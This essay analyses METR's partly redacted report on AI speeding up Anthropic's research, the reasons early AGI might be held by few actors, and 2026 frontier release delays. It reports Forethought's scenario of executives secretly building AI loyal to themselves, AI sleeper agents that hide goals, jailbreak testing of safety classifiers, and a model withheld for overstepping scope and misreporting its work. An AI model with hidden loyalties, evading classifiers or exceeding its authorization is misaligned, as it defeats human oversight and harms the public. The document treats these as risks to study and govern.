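METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and some of them did.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded the day the report came out. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The argument is reasonable, but the information is also worth a lot of money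 to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders can examine the index result and its range, but they mostly have to trust METR on the 80% figure and the lack of obstacles to further progress.

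An earlier document shows how much redaction can change a reader's impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence wasn't false. But METR concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

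The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

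### The companies' own measures

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does, using an R&D Automation Index that rates pieces of work by how much of the job Claude handles. Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Benjamin Todd projected from this data that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

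The increase is striking, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, researchers would be about 1.35 times as fast. But people spend time supervising that 26%, and AI helps a great deal with the rest, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and an AI may not be a good judge of whether it led a project or did most of the work under human direction.

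OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people give directions and set priorities. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested the claim in the same depth.

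The two companies' measures support METR's finding that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet replace them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. AI that needs help with half of its tasks can still save a team a lot of time, but the team can't expand its use of that AI faster than it adds people to help.

### Evidence that the feedback is still weak

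Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's for most of 2026:

| Date | Document | Estimate of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview | "Well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI |
| August | Risk report, public version | Less than 2x |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just under 2x, plausibly more |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x, but no sustained doubling |
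| By early November | System card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9x |

Some of these figures measure the whole acceleration and others only the part due to AI, so they don't form a trend. This difference also explains much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic and METR. If the overall acceleration is 1.9x and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI hasn't doubled the pace by itself, so Anthropic's September finding could still be correct.

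Tom Cunningham, an economist who writes for METR, and his co-authors modelled whether AI's help with research could become self-sustaining. They found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill had discussed the question in a METR note on 22 July, more than three months before the assessment of Anthropic.

Their finding is compatible with a large speed-up. Suppose one generation of AI makes research 20% faster, the next adds 10%, and the gains keep halving. Each generation still speeds up the research that produces the next, but research never reaches 1.5 times its original speed. METR measured the speed of progress, which doesn't show whether r is above 1.

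In September 2026, Ramez Naam pointed out that OpenAI's results on real research tasks looked flat. Those results should be improving if AI is quickly becoming a better researcher, so they are harder to reconcile with an intelligence explosion already under way. The same is true of his later figures for task lengths inside the company, though harder assignments may have lowered them.

But OpenAI's progress may differ from Anthropic's, and the two kinds of data measure different things. AI could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while getting only slightly better at handling a working researcher's messy requests. That would fit both sets of figures, and the acceleration METR found would then be less useful for research than it sounds.

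Most of this contrary evidence predates METR's report. Naam's September argument and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 came out before Anthropic had finished training the newest model in METR's data, so neither is a reply to the report. McCandlish replied to the report and didn't dispute the acceleration. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its safety policy.

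### Whether the acceleration will continue

The data suggest that better AI is helping a leading company improve AI faster, which is the first half of a feedback loop. Even the lower estimates of the effect are well above zero, and the index, the amount of code and the interviews all indicate a speedup. These sources aren't fully independent, because they all come from Anthropic.

An acceleration that keeps growing because of the AI it has already produced would support the second half. METR looked for obstacles that might prevent this. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power, including computing power for experiments, would stop further progress within 12 months. This bears directly on the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion, that automated researchers would run out of chips to test their ideas. But METR changed its view of the obstacles several times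 as it received more data, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

Repeating the assessment by the same method in late 2027 would be more informative than making another estimate of the present speed. If Anthropic's progress is still about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, AI will have given research a large boost that then levelled off. If it is four times as fast, with no matching increase in staff or computing power, it will be much harder to argue that AI's speedup of research isn't producing AI that speeds up research further.

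## Why early AGI might be kept in few hands

Anthropic's staff were already using models that customers couldn't buy when METR studied the company. Many people expect the same of early AGI, and they give six main reasons. Most of these reasons imply that a company would use a model for months before selling it. Government control or a very fast takeoff could shut the public out for much longer.

### Building, using and controlling AGI

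A warning that AGI will end up "in few hands" can mean that few organisations can build it, that few people are allowed to use it, or that few people control what it does. Any of these can happen without the other two.

Suppose only two companies can afford to train an AGI, and one of them publishes its model for anyone to download. There are still only two builders, but anyone with enough chips can run the model and change how it behaves, and the company can't take it back.

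Meta restricted TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, to its own Instagram and Facebook platforms, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of internal deployment by the safety organisation Apollo Research. Many other companies could build such a tool, and nobody controlled all of them.

Control of AGI can be concentrated even when access is widespread. For example, a dozen companies could sell AGI to anyone who wants it, while a new law lets the head of government rewrite every model's instructions. That one person would have the final say over what the systems do.

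Access also comes in degrees. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is rough, but a company that runs a million copies of an AGI can do far more with it than a customer who asks it fifty questions a day, even if both use the same model.

The six reasons limit different things, for different lengths of time:

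| Reason to expect restriction | What it mainly limits | How long it would probably last |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is expensive to train and run | Who can build it | Years for builders, a year or two for users |
| It could help attackers | Use of its dangerous abilities | Months for most abilities, indefinitely for a few |
| It is worth more as a researcher than as a product | Use of the newest model | Months, but again with every new model |
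| Release helps rivals | Knowledge of methods, and sometimes use | Until rivals catch up |
| Governments claim it for security | Building, use and control | Years, possibly permanently |
| Superintelligence comes before release | Use of that generation of AI | The public may never get that model |

### The gap in AI 2027

The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues about the fictional company OpenBrain combines most of these reasons. In its faster ending, access to each model develops like this:

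| Model | In use at OpenBrain | Access outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | General release in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Officials see it in February; no public release by May |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | A smaller version goes on sale in July; close US allies get limited access to the full model in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | No release; the public hears of it through a leak in October |
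| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Senior politicians, officials and military leaders by December |

At the start of 2027, about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 in the US government are supposed to know everything Agent-2 can do, and several of them are spying for China.

AI 2027 is a story by people who expect fast progress, so it isn't evidence that companies will behave this way. But the delay it describes is surprisingly moderate. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI when it starts selling a smaller version of Agent-3, which is better than a typical OpenBrain employee. The public gets this form of AGI about four months after the company starts using the full version. By then OpenBrain is close to having a far more capable system, and the public never catches up to what the company has.

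### The cost of AGI

In an 80,000 Hours interview excerpted in *News You Can Use* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought calls it "surprisingly plausible" that a tiny group, possibly one person, could control how AI is built and used. His first reason is that the chips for a leading system already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can compete. Even fewer will be able to if costs keep rising faster than most companies' budgets.

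High training costs are a good reason to expect few builders, but they also give those builders a reason to look for customers. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, while answering a single query costs a few cents. A company with high upfront costs and low costs per customer usually wants as many customers as possible.

AI prices also fall quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an average rate from Epoch AI of about 50-fold a year. If that rate continues, a task that costs $5,000 when AGI arrives would cost $100 a year later and $2 the year after that.

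The first AGI might need so many chips that its developer can't serve everyone. The price would then rise until only banks, drug companies and governments were buying. This would keep ordinary users out for only a year or two, unless prices failed to come back down.

### Help for attackers

An AGI could help someone break into a power company's computers or design a dangerous virus. If one successful attack could do enormous harm and the developer doesn't yet have safeguards that reliably prevent such misuse, the developer has a good reason to delay releasing the AGI widely.

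OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities follow this reasoning, but they also support the main objection, that a company can hold back a dangerous ability without holding back the whole model. In *AI 2027*, an outside evaluator retrains the smaller version of Agent-3 on data about biological weapons and finds it frighteningly helpful to amateurs. OpenBrain still sells access to the model, because it runs only on the company's own servers and is very hard to trick into breaking its rules. Neither protection would work if OpenBrain published the model for download. Fear of misuse is therefore a much better reason to expect that companies won't release AGI's weights than to expect that they won't sell access at all.

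Safeguards can fail, and a more capable model makes each failure worse. A careful company might need months to show that its safeguards work, and it might never release some abilities.

Safety can also be an excuse for withholding a model. In the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues put "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, because the company mainly wants to use it for research. Outsiders could partly test a real company's sincerity by checking whether it also limits what its own staff can do with the model, gives independent evaluators access, and says which safeguards would be enough for release.

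A model kept in-house can still be dangerous. Stix and colleagues point out that AI companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Internal systems may also have permission to change code or use large numbers of chips. Delaying release protects people from outside attackers, but a rogue employee, a thief or the AI itself could still do harm.

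### Worth more as a researcher than as a product

AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive workers an AI company has. According to Stix and colleagues, a company that could replace a few hundred of them with the equivalent of tens of millions might make far more from using its AI than from selling it. In 2024, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave 2029 as his median estimate for when AI would fully automate his job.

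The argument also assumes that chips are scarce, so that serving customers takes computing power away from research, and that faster research is worth more to the company than the revenue it gives up.

However, AI companies use revenue to buy chips, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold on an annualised basis in 2026. A company that stops selling its best model gives up some of that growth.

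The choice between serving customers and keeping all chips for research depends on time. In an invented example, two companies each start with 100,000 chips. One uses half of its chips to serve customers and earns enough to triple its total every year. The other keeps all its chips for research, and its investors pay for 20% more each year.

| Year | Research chips at the company that sells | Research chips at the company that doesn't |
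|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 120,000 |
| 3 | 450,000 | 144,000 |

In the first year, the secretive company has twice as many chips for research as a company that sells access, but by the third year it has less than a third as many. Secrecy makes sense if the company expects the race to be decided within about a year, or if its AI researchers find such large efficiency gains in that year that extra chips no longer matter much. A company that expects the race to last five years should sell access.

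A company can also sell a smaller model and save most of its chips for research. OpenBrain's public version costs a tenth as much to run as the full Agent-3, so customers use fewer of the chips that its researchers need. If this argument is right, the best internal model will always be ahead of the best public one, even if every model the company builds eventually leads to a product.

Anthropic's three unreleased models are consistent with a gap between internal and public models, but they don't show that the company was holding them back to do research. According to dates in The Indian Express, the newest had finished training only weeks before METR's report came out, so ordinary testing could explain the delay. If Anthropic's internal models are further ahead of its public ones in late 2027 than they were in 2026, that will be much better evidence that the company prefers using AI to selling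 it.

### Help for rivals

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some of the removed material was so sensitive that METR found it hard even to describe what was missing.

Anthropic, however, kept selling Claude while it hid its methods. Its redactions are strong evidence that companies will be secretive about how they build AGI, but weak evidence that they won't let people use AGI.

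A company may want to restrict use of its AI because rivals can be customers too. Once an AI is good at research, it improves the research of every competitor that subscribes to it. Competitors can also train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Stix and colleagues think companies may respond by "throttling" rivals' access to their best systems or by not selling those systems at all, especially if they believe that the first company to reach AGI will win nearly the whole market.

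This kind of secrecy may not work for long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI companies should protect their algorithms and models as the "crown jewels" of national power. Two years later, *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* concludes that powerful AI spread anyway. The Chinese company DeepSeek made real improvements of its own, open-weight models came within months of the best closed ones, and prices fell sharply.

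The scorecard also finds accusations of distillation credible, and defenders of secrecy can cite this in reply. Nobody outside a company can distil a model that only its staff can query, so a company that withheld its AGI might keep its lead longer than today's companies do. But it couldn't stop other researchers from having the same ideas. Once a rival has an equally good model, the company gains little from withholding its own and loses customers to the rival, so this reason for restriction should last about as long as the lead.

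### National security

A government might claim early AGI for itself if it thinks the technology would decide a war or let its spies read everyone's messages. This argument depends on the assumptions that a lead in AI can become a lasting military advantage, that public access would help enemies gain the same abilities, and that the government has the power to take control. According to the scorecard, about a third of Aschenbrenner's policy proposals are security measures.

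The spread of open-weight models weakens the first assumption. If another country is six months from having the same AI, a government that keeps it from its own citizens for years gains only a six-month advantage. Restricting access would also hurt the companies that produce the AI. In *AI 2027*, technology executives warn the US president that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and at first he only tightens the company's security requirements.

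Officials could answer that six months is enough, because thousands of copies of a very good hacker could do a great deal in that time. A government that fears being second may restrict access before it knows whether this is true. Of the six reasons, this one could keep AGI restricted for longest, because rivalry between countries has no end date and a government can forbid a sale that both the company and its customers want. Governments could also choose a milder policy, in which officials get each new model before the public does.

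### Superintelligence before the release date

A company needs time to test a model, fix its faults and prepare it for customers. If progress is fast enough, the company could have a much better model before it finishes this work. It might then skip releasing the old model and start preparing the new one, which could also be out of date before its release.

The same delay in releasing models leaves the public further behind as progress accelerates. At the historical pace, a company that holds each model for three months is three months of progress ahead of the public. At 1.9 times that pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, its lead equals nearly six months of progress at the historical pace. At ten times the historical pace, its lead equals two and a half years.

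Safe Superintelligence (SSI) planned from the start to release no products before superintelligence. Its founders announced in 2024 that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." Stix and colleagues infer that its earlier systems, including any that count as AGI, would very likely stay inside the company. That is the natural reading of the announcement, but the plan is not binding, and a company with no sales may change it when it needs to buy more chips.

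The argument depends on a fast takeoff, which a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent. AI could also shorten the release process by doing much of the testing. If the argument holds, though, it makes all the other reasons for restriction more important. A two-month safety delay or a brief government review would normally be a minor inconvenience, but here it could last for the entire period between AGI and superintelligence.

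### The case for early release

AI companies need more money than most investors can provide without seeing a product. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which KSL had reported could be the largest share offering ever, increased the pressure to sell products. Shareholders in a fast-growing company expect its sales to keep growing, and executives would have trouble explaining to them why the company's best product wasn't for sale.

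Competition adds to the pressure to release when companies are close together, because a company with a small lead loses customers by waiting. If OpenAI doesn't sell its best model, customers can go to Anthropic or Google. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors match its previous model, and it announces AGI in July 2027 after they start catching up again. Stix and colleagues predict that competition will make companies secretive, which can also be true when one company is far ahead, because it can keep selling an older model and still have the best product on the market. Early wide release is therefore most likely if several companies reach AGI at about the same time.

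OpenAI also defends release on principle. Under what it calls iterative deployment, it releases increasingly capable systems in steps, so that people and institutions can adapt before the next one arrives and the company can learn from how people use them. Outside users do find problems that a company's own staff miss. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that developers may discover an internal system's dangerous abilities only after employees have started relying on it. But iterative deployment works best when each step is small. If one model is a huge advance on the last, the wish to give people time to adapt could also justify holding it back, and OpenAI can decide that releasing a smaller version to the public is enough.

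Laws that require disclosure could make secrecy harder, depending on when a company's duties begin. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that current rules require very little disclosure about AI that companies use internally, and that most duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders. Such rules could encourage secrecy, since a company can avoid most of these duties by not releasing its model.

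Courts and regulators might be able to fix some of this without new laws. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most could be read as covering internal deployment. A few mention internal use explicitly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government knows nothing about Agent-3.

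Disclosure can also inform people about a model they aren't allowed to use. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said policymakers find it hard to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies, and that reviewers understand more when they have more access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. The report would help lawmakers decide whether to act, but it wouldn't give a hospital or a small business access to the model.

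### Who controls AGI after release

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most detailed argument against leaving AGI in few hands. Even dictators need other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. If AI can do all of these jobs, one person may be able to seize power without persuading anyone.

Forethought describes three ways AI could concentrate power in a few hands. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI company could secretly build systems loyal to her. Or a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to gain power gradually.

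The second route could begin long before any army uses robots. An executive could replace her human engineers with obedient AI, then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to her. Each generation would build the next in the same way. Eventually the company would sell a system to the military, which would test it and find nothing wrong. No human employee would know about the plan, so none could warn the public. Forethought notes that researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until a particular moment, though only as demonstrations.

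A plotter might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions after keeping other forces from intervening. The plotter might also have an enormous AI workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030, AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI if each was as efficient as a human brain.

All of this requires AI far more capable than today's, and the military routes also need robots that can replace soldiers. Armies would probably introduce such machines slowly and test them carefully. Forethought accepts that armies will be cautious but thinks a threat from a rival country could make them hurry. Its report is a good account of how a coup could work, but it doesn't establish how likely one is.

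Forethought wants companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. This is much narrower than releasing AGI to everyone. A legislature, a court and an opposition party could each have a system as capable as the president's without giving terrorists access to one, so the proposal avoids much of the conflict between preventing misuse and preventing a takeover.

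Access alone wouldn't protect anyone from an AI secretly loyal to one person, because millions of people could use it every day without noticing the loyalty. Selling it more widely would help that person by putting the AI in more offices and government departments. Forethought recommends that auditors look for hidden loyalties by examining the model itself, its training data and the code that produced it, which companies don't give to ordinary customers.

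## How long frontier models have been held back

When AI companies gave a leading model to selected outsiders first in 2026, they usually began selling it, or an equally capable model, to any paying customer between one day and nine weeks later. They have kept some of the models' abilities, mainly in hacking and biology, from ordinary customers for much longer.

### The release dates

In the table, general release means that anyone willing to pay can use the model. Companies rarely announce when their own staff start using a model, so most entries for internal use give only the latest date it could have begun.

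| Model | First internal use | Restricted release | General release | Stated reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | By February 2019 | A few research partners during 2019 | 5 November 2019 | Fake news, spam and other misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Before April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never; Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June | Safeguards against misuse not ready |
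| GPT-6 Astra | Before September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | From 4 September | Stronger security and monitoring |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Before 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | About 14 October | Testing and refining safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 | None | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November | Didn't keep to its instructions well enough |
| Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 | Training ended between July and October 2026 | None known | Still unreleased on 5 November | None given |

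OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one after 264 days, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published a replica.

OpenAI couldn't take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it, but the companies behind the 2026 models can shut off access to theirs, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. A company needs less confidence before a release that it can reverse, so the fall in delays from nine months to a few weeks doesn't show that companies have become less careful.

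The longest wait of 2026 that ended in a release was for Mythos. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group in April, it said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. Fable 5 followed 63 days later, at less than half the price. Anthropic was still short of computing power, so it included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June and planned to charge for use after that until it had enough capacity.

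GPT-6 Astra reached business customers and people on OpenAI's $100 and $200 monthly plans a day after its first outside users, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Google's Argon took two weeks, and Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that people on Google's free plan still couldn't use it. These delays exclude the time when only employees had the model. Thousands of Google's staff were already using Argon when Google announced it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

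OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior rather than concern about how customers might use it. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers could still buy GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation, and they got GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

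GPT-6.2 Astra had no restricted stage. Subscribers and developers could use it on the day it was announced, although OpenAI rates it "critical" for cybersecurity. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development. If companies prefer to keep AI that can do AI research for themselves, OpenAI could have started with this model, but it sold access instead. However, a model that helps researchers is far from one that replaces them, and OpenAI may have had a better model in-house.

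### Models that may never go on sale

The three unreleased models in METR's November report are the best evidence of what a company has before its customers do. The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July, so by 5 November it had been finished for three to four months. Four days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether that model was one of METR's three. If it was Model 4, which finished training in September or October, customers waited ten weeks at most. If it was Model 2, they waited more than three months, and two newer models were still unreleased.

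A finished model can also be useful without becoming a product. In 2024 Anthropic promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus, then removed the promise from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two explanations. Bloomberg reported that the model was behind schedule and that AI companies were disappointed with their latest large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the model worked well, but that Anthropic used it to generate training data and to judge the answers of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged five times as much for output from its previous Opus model as for output from Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model once a small one could do nearly the same work.

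If SemiAnalysis is right, the public got much of the model's ability but never the model itself. This is less worrying than a company keeping both to itself, but outsiders could not tell the two cases apart at first. A model can also stay unreleased because it isn't worth selling. METR's list, for example, includes a model called "Unreleased 2022", which would not be considered powerful today.

Other models are purely for research. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports that an internal model OpenAI never meant to release played the main part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Withholding the model from customers did not prevent the break-in.

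### Withholding one ability

Anthropic and OpenAI now mostly sell the model and withhold part of what it can do. With Fable 5, for example, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If they detect hacking, risky biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. In the rest, customers got practically the same performance as users of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

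The 5% matters a great deal to some users. At first the classifiers blocked most biology requests, so a cancer researcher had a much worse product than a lawyer. Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. Fable 5.2 triggered about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

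Developers have held back some abilities for longer than the models themselves by blocking them in public versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that, seven months after Mythos Preview, organisations still had to apply for Mythos and show that they wanted it for security or biomedical work. It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic held back the model for nine weeks and its hacking skills for more than seven months. OpenAI made the same distinction with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses to write working exploits.

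This arrangement works only if the blocks are hard to evade. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on every kind of request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. If nobody could build reliable classifiers for an AGI, its developer would have to sell all of its abilities or none.

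A company can also limit a model's abilities during training. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, limiting their gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. Help Net Security reports that in those skills they ended up roughly level with Opus 5.5, an earlier and otherwise weaker model. Customers can't apply for access to the stronger skills because neither version has them.

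That precedent may be the most relevant one for early AGI. A company could sell a system that does the work of lawyers, accountants and engineers while keeping for itself the version that improves AI. The public would then have AGI by most definitions, but without the capability that leads to superintelligence.

### Who got access first

All three companies chose their early users mainly from people who defend computer systems:

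| Programme | Who could join | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, from April) | Selected security teams and makers of critical software | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 without the blocks on hacking tasks |
| Verification programmes (Anthropic, by November) | Organisations that apply, for security or life sciences | Mythos 5.2 |
| Daybreak (OpenAI) | Vetted security specialists | Astra with fewer limits, for testing vulnerabilities and analysing malware |
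| Fairwind (Google) | Vetted organisations, including governments | Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails |

The delay is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Glasswing's partners included Apple and Nvidia. Anthropic picked the first members itself and added others in consultation with the US government. In June it was planning a more standard application process but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That process existed by November.

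Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains that Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it. When Argon went on general sale, Google also said it would open Fairwind to hundreds of new partners, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. Even after the general release, Fairwind's members still had something the public couldn't buy.

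The Mythos models gave those with access considerable capabilities. Axios reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. One test measured how many of 1,829 already known security flaws a model could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, running without its safeguards, found 81.3%. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of its predecessor's bug search. Outside security, Anthropic says its protein designers did parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5. Most of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, who have reasons to praise the models.

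People outside the programmes benefit too, since anyone who uses Firefox is safer once Mozilla has fixed it. But a small company with its own software had to wait or hope that somebody would check it. Anthropic has since partly solved this by letting enterprise customers have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, without giving them unrestricted use of the model.

### How quickly others catch up

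A company can control when it releases a model, but not how quickly its competitors progress. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 27 days when Google announced Argon. Argon matched Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

By mid-November, models from three companies scored within five points of each other on a newer version of the index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as the original Astra, which was OpenAI's most advanced model when it was released eleven weeks earlier. Sol cost $1.01 per task, about a sixth of the original Astra's $6.24.

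Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. By the Institute's estimate, hackers should have been able to download a model comparable to the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026, with no classifier to block them. An average lag can't show that such a model appeared on time, but it does suggest that restricting an ability mainly gives defenders a few extra months.

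These lags are mostly measured from models that outsiders can test. If a company keeps its best model internal for three months and open-weight developers need another four to match it, the public is seven months behind the company's own staff.

If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can grow even when a lag or release delay stays the same length. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old pace, so a four-month lag equals 7.6 months of progress at the old pace. At five times the old pace, it would equal 20 months.

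How large the difference becomes depends on whether followers speed up as well. Suppose they are four months behind when the leader suddenly starts working at 1.9 times its old pace. A year later, three outcomes are possible:

| What the followers do | Difference, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the old pace | 14.8 | 7.8 months |
| Reach 1.9x four months after the leader | 7.6 | 4 months |
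| Reach 1.9x at the same time as the leader | 4 | 2.1 months |

A steady four-month lag would therefore mean that followers are accelerating too, but later. Otherwise the lag would soon grow, which should be visible in Epoch's next estimates. The 1.9 figure also describes only one company. With the 1.4 that METR calculated for all developers together, four months would contain only 5.6 months of progress at the earlier pace.

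Developers that trail the leaders can speed up their progress by using the leaders' models for research or by distilling them. Anthropic says distillation happens on an industrial scale and reports that the methods now protecting Fable 5.2 cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If other companies achieve the same, open-weight models may fall further behind.

### Why AGI could take longer to reach the public

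Apart from GPT-2, the record covers only a few models from a few months of close competition. A company that reached AGI a year before anyone else would face less pressure to release it. Of the models in the table, GPT-2 came closest to having no commercial rival, and the public waited longest for it, though OpenAI wasn't trying to sell it.

The table also leaves out any model that a company has kept secret. The public knows about Models 2, 3 and 4 through METR's report, and no outside group has published a similar study of OpenAI or Google. If either had kept a much better system to itself for a year, the public record would look the same, so short known delays are weak evidence that long ones don't happen.

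OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says many of the company's employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, which customers can also buy, as their default model. This is some evidence that OpenAI isn't holding back a far better model, since employees with access to one would presumably use it unless it was too expensive for everyday work or reserved for a small team.

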